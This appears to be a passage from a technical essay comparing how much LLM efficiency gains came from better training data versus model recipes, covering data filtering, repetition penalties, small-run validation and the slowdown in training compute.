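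The combined rate is also low compared with the historical estimates. Even the lowest of those, 2.7× a year, compounds to nearly 400× over six years. The grid leaves out several things that could explain the difference. OLMo-2 is a dense model trained with AdamW, so the 3.7× excludes any gains from mixtures of experts or Muon. The correction to the Kaplan rule provides almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP. The experiment also covers only pretraining with public methods. Upward bias in the historical estimates may also explain some of the difference.

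### How well the experiment measures data

The choice of test probably favours data. Pages for FineWeb-Edu and Ultra-FineWeb were selected partly by how much they raised scores on benchmarks of school and general knowledge, and OLMES includes two of those benchmarks, MMLU and ARC. Designers of optimizers and normalisation layers usually aim for lower loss or a more stable run. The test therefore measures the goal of the data work directly, but the goal of the recipe work only indirectly. The gain from data could have been far smaller than 12× if measured on ordinary web text, where FineWeb-Edu made predictions worse.

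Patel and Han chose benchmarks because loss on a fixed text is hard to interpret when the training data varies. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias well, whatever its general ability. A partial remedy is to measure loss on text that none of the models has seen and that resembles a use people care about. OpenAI did this for 13 base models it has trained since GPT-3.5, using code from its own codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI changed data, methods and compute between the models, so the acceleration can't be attributed to any one of the three. In a grid, the same test would favour whichever corpus contained the most code.

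Benchmark scores are also noisy in models this small. If the average score rises by three points for each tenfold increase in compute, a one-point error changes the estimated gain by a factor of 2.2, enough to turn 12× into 5.6× or 26×. Patel and Han ran several seeds to reduce the uncertainty in their main estimates, but only one seed for each combination in the grid of scores. Individual cells are therefore much less reliable than the overall trend.

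Small training runs predict results on some benchmarks better than on others. Ai2, which also developed OLMES, ranked 25 datasets by training models on each and averaging over three seeds. Among the ten tasks, results on MMLU and the easier ARC questions were highly predictable from runs with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. Ai2 could also predict results on programming tests, which small models almost always fail, by measuring the probability a model gave to the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. A future grid could use the same measure to include harder skills than OLMES covers.

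Patel and Han did only limited tuning of each combination, which could push the recipe gain in either direction. Hyperparameters count as part of a recipe, so a badly chosen learning rate in an old recipe makes newer ones look better. Wen and colleagues' optimizer comparison showed that correcting the learning rate in the GPT-3 recipe can by itself make a small model train up to twice as fast. A careful developer could have made that correction in 2020, so some of the 3.7× may not reflect new ideas. On the other hand, Ai2 designed OLMo-2 for models with billions of parameters, and some of its settings may not suit a model with 290 million.

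The Pile did noticeably worse than its date would suggest. It combines web pages with books, scientific papers, legal documents, code and other sources, many of which have little to do with OLMES questions. This may explain its low scores, and it fits the finding by Li and colleagues that adding such sources to well-filtered web text lowers average scores. A newer corpus is therefore not always better for a given test. The result of Millidge's four-run version would also have depended heavily on the choice of old corpus. If the Pile had been the only one, the gain from data would have looked larger than with a better corpus of similar age.

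The experiment also included no synthetic data, and Patel and Han say they have not studied whether such data can extend a corpus without harming the model. Frontier developers use a lot of synthetic data, along with material from paid experts. These sources may have widened data's lead since 2023, or they may have added little beyond what filtering already achieves. In *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training*, Idahl cites similar gains of 6× to 9× from curation, filtering and synthetic text, and argues that open projects should devote at least 80 percent of their development compute to data. Those figures have different baselines from the 12×, so they support only its rough size.

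Finally, a corpus might suit one design better than another. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) is designed to detect this. It trains models of three architectures on text from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and, separately, on BabyLM, a mixture of child-directed speech, dialogue and simple articles. It also trains small models on each corpus with and without distillation, and repeats the runs with a second seed. The corpora contain at most 37 million words, so the models are even further from practical use than Patel and Han's. Holding everything else equal is also hard. The researchers matched the corpora by number of words, but BabyLM needs 1.95 tokens per word and Britannica 1.42, so one pass through the same number of words takes about 37 percent more compute on BabyLM.

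### Recipes that make larger runs possible

Patel and Han warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think it mainly made larger amounts of compute usable, and did much less to save compute at a given size. As models, texts and clusters grow, gradients explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. A recipe that prevents these failures may have almost no effect on a model with 290 million parameters.

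They point to Millidge's *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), which describes several such cases, including QK normalisation. In attention, a Transformer compares each token with earlier ones by multiplying two lists of numbers, a query and a key, term by term and adding up the results. A function called softmax then exponentiates these scores, so the best matches get most of the weight. To focus sharply on a few tokens, the model has to make the queries and keys larger. In a wider model, each score sums more terms and varies more, and the exponential magnifies the differences until they exceed what low-precision numbers can represent, which makes the loss spike. QK normalisation prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys. It hardly changes the loss of a small model, but large models need it to train reliably.

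Other changes ease memory limits. To produce each new token, a model has to read the stored keys and values for all earlier tokens. Grouped-query attention lets several queries share one set of keys and values, so the chip has less to read. According to Millidge, this and related methods increased practical text lengths from thousands of tokens to hundreds of thousands. Mixtures of experts also allow models of about 10 trillion parameters, whereas the largest dense models have hundreds of billions.

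The efficiency gain is a poor measure of such changes. Suppose a recipe without QK normalisation fails in every run above 10^23 FLOP. Adding QK normalisation gives a gain of about 1× at 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^25 FLOP the gain has no finite value, because the old recipe cannot match the new one with any amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues note the same problem in their definition, which breaks down when the old method stops improving. The measure also misses faster ways to do the same calculation, such as FlashAttention. FlashAttention can shorten some training runs to a third of the time, but it leaves the number of operations unchanged, so it shows no gain in an experiment with fixed FLOP budgets.

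This is a good reason not to read 3.7× as the whole value of six years of model research, though Patel and Han did not test the argument. The 12× for data reflects only the quality of the text, so it also leaves out the contribution of larger web crawls, which made big runs possible just as stable architectures did. OpenWebText contains only about 9 billion tokens. That is enough for every run in the grid, but a Chinchilla-optimal run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 14 trillion, so a developer would have to repeat OpenWebText more than 1,500 times. It is a separate question whether the quality gain holds in larger runs.

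### Comparisons that change several things at once

The other evidence on data and design comes from less controlled comparisons. In one, the cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold. OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (Karpathy, 2026) reports that nanochat passed GPT-2's score on CORE, an average of 22 benchmarks, after three hours on eight H100s. Karpathy credits the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data but does not estimate how much each contributed.

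Steven Byrnes attempted that division in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guessing 8× for data and 5× for learning algorithms. On those guesses, data supplied 56 percent of the two factors' combined doublings, a little less than in the grid. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because both factors are guesses and many other combinations would fit. The strongest argument for a large data factor is that GPT-2 trained on pages linked on Reddit, while nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose makers selected for the sort of knowledge that CORE tests.

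A later change to nanochat isolates the effect of data somewhat better. In March 2026, its contributors replaced FineWeb-Edu with Nvidia's ClimbMix dataset, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a speedup of about 1.37×. The true gain is probably a bit smaller because the earlier run had passed the target by a wider margin, and the contributors may also have adjusted other settings at the same time. Still, the saving is sizeable given that FineWeb-Edu was already a good dataset.

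The NanoGPT speedrun, by contrast, suggests that large gains are possible without better data. Contestants try to train a small GPT-2 model to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100s. The dataset is fixed, so all the progress has to come from the recipe and the software. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 3 minutes in January 2025, and later to 2 minutes and 20 seconds. This 19-fold improvement is five times the recipe gain in Patel and Han's experiment, and it took much less time.

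The evaluation group METR (2026) treats the speedrun as useful evidence about AI research because training a language model is a real research task and the record is public. However, the speedrun measures clock time rather than compute efficiency, so contestants gain from faster attention software and 8-bit arithmetic as well as from Muon and better architecture. They also tune everything to one small model and one target. Byrnes suggests that such work can speed up a rough first implementation by perhaps 20×, but that the gains have a limit. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that recipes and software can improve a great deal on a fixed dataset. It is weaker evidence about how much of that improvement carries over to other models, and it can't show what better data would have added.

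In a third comparison, which started an argument among readers of Byrnes's post, one reader plotted scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, against training compute for three families of models. DeepMind's Gopher models, from 2021, needed roughly a tenth of the compute to reach the same scores as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two open families from 2023, even though Gopher followed the less efficient Kaplan rule. None of the three families used distillation or data aimed at benchmarks, and the reader found no method in the Gopher paper that would explain the gap. The reader took this as a sign that large gains come from something other than published methods or the kinds of data work Byrnes had emphasised.

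Byrnes replied that ordinary data could explain it. Gopher's corpus, MassiveText, includes 2.7 terabytes of news and about 2.1 terabytes of books, and the books made up 27 percent of the text used to train the models. Cerebras-GPT and Pythia trained on the Pile, which has about a twentieth as much book text. Byrnes thought better-tuned settings at DeepMind could also explain it, and considered the case weak evidence either way, perhaps leaning towards data because the older models were better.

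Patel and Han's later result somewhat strengthens the data explanation. Both of the weaker families used the Pile, which also did poorly in the grid. The grid used the same recipe for every corpus and included HellaSwag among its ten tests. Settling the matter would require training a Pythia model on MassiveText, which DeepMind never released.

Researchers can also look for patterns across many released models. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) catalogues the architecture and data of 92 open base models and uses these features to predict their scores. This costs far less than training a grid of models and covers many more designs. But developers who improve their data usually update their recipe at the same time, so researchers using this method may mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Controlled swaps avoid that problem, so Patel and Han's experiment deserves more weight despite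 its small size.

### Why the scaling experiments give data a smaller part

Gundlach and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule, and estimated that data contributed no more than about 3×.

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | LSTM | GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText |
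| Period | 2012–2023 | 2019–2025 |
| Measure | Loss on web text | Score on ten benchmarks |
| Scale of the result | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, by extrapolation | 10^19 FLOP |
| Gain from model design | 3,360× | 3.7× |
| Gain from data | Up to about 3×, from other studies | 12.0× |

The 3× and the 12× rest on very different evidence. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same corpus, C4, so their experiments don't measure the effect of data. They took the 3× from Li and colleagues, who found that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues call this figure highly uncertain and leave it out of the 3,360×. They add that Li and colleagues claim about 10× for their own new dataset, and they cite Patel and Han to suggest that newer corpora such as Ultra-FineWeb could matter more. Li and colleagues' dataset and FineWeb-Edu appeared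 in 2024, and Ultra-FineWeb in 2025, so all three fall outside the period Gundlach and colleagues studied. Both figures for data could therefore be about right if much of the improvement in open corpora came after 2023.

The two studies roughly agree on the gains from model design. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 1.33× or 2.7× from modernising a 2017 Transformer. This is of the same order as Patel and Han's 3.7×, which covers a later period and more settings. Neither study found anything close to a hundredfold gain from changes to the Transformer since its invention. Byrnes, drawing partly on Gundlach and colleagues, likewise estimates that such changes have yielded less than 10× since 2018.

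Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 20× to 50× gain at around 10^19 FLOP, the top of Patel and Han's compute range. If the grid had started from an LSTM, the gain from design would have been roughly 75× to 185× instead of 3.7×, and data's share of the doublings would have fallen from two thirds to about one third, even with the same data. This calculation slightly understates data's share, since corpora also improved between 2012 and 2019. The Transformer's advantage is greater in larger runs, so data's share would be smaller there if the gain from data stayed the same.

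The choice of measure works in the same direction, because a study that measures loss on C4 would show little gain from selecting pages for their educational value. The 6.5-fold gap between the 3,360× and the historical total of 22,000× is not an estimate of what data contributed, because Ho and colleagues also derived that total from loss. Gundlach and colleagues list tokenizers, smaller innovations and errors in their own exponents as other possible sources of the gap.

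The explanations based on data and on scale are therefore compatible. Any explanation of why a model from 2023 is so much more efficient than one from 2012 has to begin with the Transformer and the growth in compute that made it so valuable. Nearly all small open models between 2019 and 2025 were already Transformers, and their improvement over that period came mainly from better training data. This second comparison is closer to the choice developers have today, since they can still train on a better corpus but would not seriously consider going back to an LSTM.

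## Whether data gains hold at larger scale

Patel and Han measured their 12× gain from better data in runs of at most 10^19 FLOP, none of which had to repeat any text. The largest runs of 2026 use about a hundred million times as much compute. Patel and Han suggest that the gain may be smaller at that scale, because a big model has capacity to spare for mediocre text and a strictly filtered corpus soon runs out.

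### What repetition costs

Suppose a developer has 100 trillion tokens of web text and a filter that keeps the best 5 percent. To train a model on 50 trillion tokens, the developer would have to use the filtered 5 trillion ten times, whereas without the filter they could use half of the original text once.

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes over the same text and compared them with models trained on fresh text. A second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text. The average value of all repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes in runs with 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300.

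At 300 tokens per parameter, the ten passes are therefore worth about 5 + 0.5 × 45 = 27.5 trillion fresh tokens. Suppose also that a fresh filtered token is worth 2.6 unfiltered ones, roughly the gain from DataComp-LM's filter implied by the BETR experiments. The advantage of filtering then depends on the length of the run:

| Tokens in the run | Passes over the filtered text | Worth in fresh filtered tokens | Worth in unfiltered tokens | Gain from filtering |
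|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5 trillion | 13 trillion | 2.6× |
| 10 trillion | 2 | 9.5 trillion | 25 trillion | 2.5× |
| 40 trillion | 8 | 28 trillion | 72 trillion | 1.8× |
| 50 trillion | 10 | 28 trillion | 72 trillion | 1.4× |
| 100 trillion | 20 | 28 trillion | 72 trillion | 0.7× |

The last row assumes that passes after the tenth add nothing. On these figures, the filter still helps in the 50-trillion-token run, but little more than half as much as it did with fresh text, and it makes the model worse in a run twice as long. The figures are only illustrative, since they come from applying measurements of very small models to one with about 170 billion parameters.

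Repetition can also make a model worse. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, point out that the older formula for repeated data allows extra passes to become worthless but never harmful. They trained hundreds of models and added a penalty to the Chinchilla scaling law, which in its simplest form is:

P × R × N/U

R is the number of passes after the first, N is the number of parameters, U is the number of unique tokens, and P is a fitted constant. In the example, R is 9 and U is 5 trillion. With 300 tokens per parameter, R × N/U is 0.3. With 20 tokens per parameter, the model has 2.5 trillion parameters and R × N/U is 4.5, so the penalty is 15 times as large. Chai and Xiong found that almost the same expression described the extra loss in their runs.

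The penalty changes how a developer should divide compute between model size and passes over the data. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the best choice under the ordinary Chinchilla law is a model of 700 million parameters trained for ten passes. With the penalty included, it is a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for the smaller one.

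Developers can reduce the problem in several ways. Lovelace and colleagues cut the penalty by about 70 percent by raising weight decay to ten times its usual strength. Developers can also mix the scarce text with fresh text of other kinds. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models this way at Apple and found that the best number of passes over the scarce text could reach 15 to 20.

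Sedova and colleagues also tried loosening a quality filter instead of repeating its best pages. The top 5 percent of pages worked best in short runs, but the top 10 percent overtook them after about 5 billion training tokens. By 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent. They measured this loss on the same text that had served as the filter's example of quality, so the test should have favoured the strict filter.

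Repeating data a moderate number of times is still often worthwhile. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that training on Wikipedia text twice worked almost as well as having twice as much of it, while heavier repetition did much worse. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two mixture-of-experts models whose developers chose four passes over 570 billion high-quality tokens rather than one pass over a larger, weaker corpus. For German, where good text is scarcer, *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that a strictly filtered subset still beat fresh random pages well beyond four passes. How strictly to filter seems to depend on the corpus as well as the length of the run.

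### When no filter was best

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took this reasoning to its limit and asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. They drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from the 240-trillion-token Common Crawl pool behind DataComp-LM. They then trained models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters, for as many passes as still helped or as they could afford. On the smallest sample they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

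| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% |
| Pages without excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| Pages in English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (the three above and similar rules) | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline (also deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% |

The raw, unfiltered text gave the worst results with little compute but the best with enough compute, provided the model had at least 330 million parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the raw text had the lowest loss, 3.37. Mohri and colleagues averaged the loss over three test texts, two of which consist of educational or synthetic writing, so they did not choose a test that favours raw web pages. Results on three easy benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

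Larger models can learn even from scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with the words in random order to the training data. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with these pages than without them, while a model with 15 million parameters did worse with them however long it trained. Scrambled text still contains some information, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" and "Paris" close together. One explanation for the difference is that a large model can handle good and bad text with separate parts of its network, while a small one has to use the same parameters for both.

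The shortage of filtered text explains much of the result. RefinedWeb's rules leave about 87 million tokens of the smallest sample, or a quarter of a token per parameter for the 330-million-parameter model. DCLM-Baseline's leave only 14 million. When Mohri and colleagues replaced these with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, the raw sample still gave better results, but 100 million tokens is also very little for such models. A frontier developer has far more text to work with. RefinedWeb's rules would leave about 31 trillion tokens of the full pool, or 31 per parameter for a trillion-parameter model.

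Mohri and colleagues therefore tested how the crossover moves as the pool grows. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample to beat one trained on RefinedWeb, three passes over a 2-billion-token sample and ten over the 10-billion-token one. Larger models needed fewer passes. Extending these trends to the full pool, they predict that raw text would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10^30 FLOP.

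A training run of 10^30 FLOP would use about a thousand times the compute of GPT-6 Astra, and is four to five years away if training compute keeps growing 5× a year. It would need a model with about 170 trillion parameters under the version of the calculation that assumes four passes over the pool, or about 17 trillion parameters and some 40 passes under the version that assumes 600 tokens per parameter. Both versions extrapolate the trend in pool size by a factor of 24,000, and both compare raw text only with RefinedWeb.

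Filtering therefore still makes sense at the scale of 2026, as Mohri and colleagues say it does whenever compute is the limit. Their result is more useful as evidence that filtering helps less as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already found a similar pattern in models that learn from pictures and captions, where completely uncurated data did better than a fixed curated set after 35 passes. Forethought's notes on scale-dependent methods cite the language-model result as an example of a gain that shrinks with compute, unlike architectural gains such as the Transformer's.

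### Exponent or constant?

So far the gain has shrunk because good text runs out. Even with plenty of fresh text, the gain could change with scale if curation alters the scaling law's exponents as well as its constants.

In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues tested whether gains from better data hold at larger scale. They made 23 versions of a web corpus, 14 by filtering and nine with synthetic text, and fitted a scaling law to each using over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The laws differed in both their exponents and their constants, and data that made the loss fall more steeply tended to start it from a higher point. The curves therefore crossed frequently, and the best dataset at small scale was often not the best at large scale.

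The size of these effects is hard to believe. Removing exact duplicates cut 17 percent of the text and supposedly gave a 100× efficiency gain, whereas Penedo and colleagues saw hardly any improvement from much heavier deduplication. The fitted irreducible loss is also suspiciously low, between 0.05 and 0.50 for five of the filtered datasets, compared with 1.4 to 1.5 for the synthetic ones. Underestimating the irreducible loss makes the fitted exponent too small, so some of the differences between exponents may come from the fitting.

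Other evidence is mixed. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) describes earlier work on translation in which moderate noise in the data shifted the scaling curve without changing its exponent, as Liu and Gore's theory predicts. *ScalingFilter* (2024) found that loss falls more steeply with model size on Wikipedia and books than on raw web pages. But that comparison used existing GPT-2 models, so it shows how predictable each kind of text becomes to a larger model and gives little evidence about the effect of training on that text.

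Curation can probably change the scaling exponent, but nobody has precisely measured by how much. Even if the exponents were identical with and without curation, a strict filter's gain would shrink at larger scale because the model would have to train on repeated data.

### How well small runs choose between datasets

A developer has to pick a dataset before the large run, and can do so with little compute only if small models rank datasets in the same order as large ones. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 25 datasets that Ai2 ranked using models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, each trained on 100 tokens per parameter. For each pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that did better with a small model also did better with the largest.

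Comparing two corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models identified the better one about 80 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing, and used roughly 2 percent of the larger model's compute. With 25 corpora there are 300 pairs, so about 60 of the choices were wrong, presumably often because the two corpora were nearly equal. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking the corpora at one size. This suggests that real crossovers, where the better corpus changes with scale, were fairly rare in the range of sizes they tested. The score curves did cross often, but much of that may be noise, because scores for the same corpus could vary between runs with a standard deviation of up to two points.

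Part of the remaining error comes from the training settings. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared DCLM-Baseline with a more strictly deduplicated version, using a model with 125 million parameters. DCLM-Baseline gave better results at one learning rate and worse results at a slightly higher one. As in the optimizer comparison, identical settings are not a fair test, because the team training the large model will tune them to whichever dataset it receives.

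Their remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than normal. Each update then changes the model only slightly, and its effect on the test loss depends mainly on whether the training text and the test text push the parameters in the same direction. With larger steps, the curvature of the loss also matters and can reverse the ranking of datasets. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models and a larger, individually tuned one was below 0.75 at normal learning rates and above 0.92 at very low ones. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) likewise found that small models can reliably estimate data quality, defined as the data's effect on training.

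Given these results, the argument for expensive validation runs is weaker for data than for architecture. A developer can compare two text extractors or two classifiers on small models and usually get the right answer, and the text itself won't make a long run unstable the way an optimizer can. But DataDecide seems to have no counterpart for architectures, so the contrast is partly a judgement. DataDecide's largest runs also used less than a millionth of the compute of GPT-6 Astra. Because their curves crossed, however, Ardalani and colleagues recommend testing data at or near the final scale.

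Small tests are most likely to mislead about how strictly to filter. A strict filter can leave enough data for a small run but too little for a frontier run, which would then have to repeat data. The shortage won't appear in the small run, so the strict filter will look better than it should. Wang, Wu and colleagues train on each dataset only once and leave repeated data to future work.

Developers can partly correct for this by shrinking the corpus along with the model. In the earlier example, a model with about 170 billion parameters read 5 trillion tokens ten times. A model with 170 million parameters that reads 5 billion tokens ten times has the same R × N/U, so the formula predicts the same penalty, and the test takes only a millionth of the compute. But Mohri and colleagues found that small models are also worse at learning from poor text, so even this test would underestimate how well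 the looser filter does at larger scale.

If most data choices take little compute to test, AI systems could do much of the testing. Patel and Han report that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said many past improvements in training data look like something automated researchers could find by trying different datasets and measuring the results. A DataDecide run with 150 million parameters takes about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP, so 10,000 of them would take about 1/7,000 of the compute of a 10^27 FLOP run. Progress on data might therefore speed up considerably once AI can do the research, as long as there are still better datasets to find.

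### The stock of text

Mohri and colleagues cite an estimate that the internet holds 200 to 500 trillion tokens of text. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 58 trillion. At 300 tokens per parameter, which makes the model smaller and cheaper to run, it needs about 220 trillion. Both figures grow with the square root of compute, or about 2.2× a year if compute grows 5× a year. Within three years, a run at 20 tokens per parameter would need 500 trillion tokens, the high estimate for all the text on the internet before filtering. A filter that keeps 5 percent of that text leaves 25 trillion tokens, less than half of the 58 trillion needed today.

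Synthetic text could extend the supply. In experiments by Ardalani and colleagues, mixtures of natural and rephrased text did better than either alone, and the best ratio changed with scale. This result and the gains from BeyondWeb suggest that rewritten text is useful, but they do not establish that a developer could keep enlarging a corpus this way for a frontier run. Patel and Han list as an open question whether it is better to train on model-written variations of a small, excellent corpus or to repeat the corpus itself.

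The effect of synthetic text on filtering is also uncertain. Mohri and colleagues reason that if poor web pages contain useful information, synthetic text would only postpone the point at which unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text. If the poor pages mainly help by preventing overfitting, synthetic text might prevent it better.

### Whether data shortages would stop progress

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that limits on the quantity and quality of data already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, but argues that they will slow progress, not stop it. The essay is mainly about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and improve the software very quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly.

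Forethought argues that forecasts based on efficiency gains do not require a growing corpus, because such gains by definition mean getting the same ability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in every experiment. Forethought says that a shortage of good web text held back progress in 2025, but that reinforcement learning made up for it.

Data quality is a harder problem for the argument, because much of the measured efficiency gain may have come from better data. Until now, developers have mostly improved data by using what people already know, through filtering, paid experts and tasks built from existing software. Once AI is better than the best experts, it will have to create better examples itself, by thinking longer or setting problems whose answers are easy to check. Forethought expects this to take more effort but thinks it is feasible, because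 checking an answer is often easier than finding it.

Training data is also scarce for newly invented methods. Today's models learned about the Transformer from a huge number of tutorials, discussions and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it, and current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. The developer would have to generate varied examples or find a training method that needs fewer.

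Forethought's argument that progress would still accelerate assumes that these handicaps stay about the same at every stage. Suppose successive advances would otherwise take 10, 8 and 6.4 months. If each takes 50 percent longer, they take 15, 12 and 9.6 months, and the pace still quickens. But if the multiplier on each advance's duration grows by 30 percent at each step, every advance takes 4 percent longer than the one before. Constructing data could become steadily harder as models move further beyond anything people can demonstrate or check, and the essay offers no measurements that rule this out. Its best evidence is the indirect observation that data in many areas has already come close to expert quality, and progress there may not have slowed. Forethought would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the length of the explosion, but this is a judgement, not a model's output.

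## Progress when training compute stops growing

If efficiency gains depend on growing compute, progress should slow when that growth stops. How much it slows depends on which kind of compute is limited. A developer might keep its final training runs the same size while buying more chips for experiments, or it might have to do everything with a fixed stock of chips. No frontier developer has worked for long with a fixed stock, but in 2025 OpenAI released a new flagship model that used a smaller training run than its predecessor.

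### GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times more training compute for each new generation of GPT. Continuing this pattern would have required about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining for GPT-5, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer. Instead, OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). GPT-5 still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

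Epoch AI attributes this to post-training. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By a rough estimate, a developer using these methods could cut pretraining compute tenfold and get the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one that previously needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training.

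OpenAI could have applied the same post-training methods to GPT-4.5 instead. But post-training a larger model takes more time and compute, and the methods still needed a lot of testing and high-quality data. Competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, left little time to do the testing or collect the data.

The saving was also temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then require a larger training run overall. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, and it did. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's Aidan Clark called GPT-6 Astra the company's largest-scale training run.

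GPT-5 was part of a longer slowdown in the growth of training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. If they had followed the trend for the very largest runs, which was 5× a year, they would have used more than 50 times as much. Yet capabilities rose quickly. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In the Epoch AI essay on software progress, Anson Ho suggests that improved data probably explains the recent gains better than scale-dependent methods do.

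Models can therefore improve quickly for a year or two without much larger final training runs, but this doesn't mean they can improve without more compute. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. Big models may also have helped to train smaller ones. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3, a 2025 reasoning model, from GPT-4.5.

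The effect of the return to larger runs is hard to measure. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index, compared with 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At 14 points a year, the difference is about three and a half months of progress. Clark said that OpenAI's tests during pretraining showed a larger jump from Sol to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. OpenAI changed its methods as well as the size of the run, so neither comparison isolates the effect of compute.

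### Past progress at a constant scale

Forethought used results from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate how much efficiency would have improved between 2017 and 2025 if training runs had stayed the same size:

| Size of training runs | Efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Growing as they did historically | 21,400× | about 7 months |
| Constant at 10^18 FLOP | 155× | about 13 months |

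These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. In the latest version, the gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360× with growing compute, and the fitted curves imply a gain of about 160× at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The doubling time is then roughly 11 months with growing compute and 18 months with constant compute. Holding compute constant slows progress by between a third and a half, depending on the version.

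Even the slower rate may overstate future progress. Most of the gain at 10^18 FLOP comes from replacing the LSTM with the Transformer, which developers can do only once. The other design changes counted in the latest version together give a gain of only 2.6×.

However, the calculation leaves out better data. Patel and Han's grid includes it, and at a fixed 10^19 FLOP they found a combined gain of about 15× over six years, or a doubling every 18 months. That is probably the best direct estimate of past progress at a fixed scale, although it excludes synthetic data and post-training.

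Both calculations fix the size of the run in which developers use a method, but not the compute that researchers used to invent it. Whitfill and colleagues model a slowdown in research compute too. They assume that efficiency A improves at a rate proportional to

A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β determines how quickly further gains become harder to find, and λ determines how much extra experimental compute helps. With E growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that of E. If the growth of both training and research compute halves, so does the growth of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete. Its doubling time would rise from seven months to 14.

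Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A model that completes month-long software tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and one that completes them 80 percent of the time would arrive seven years later than under the simple trend.

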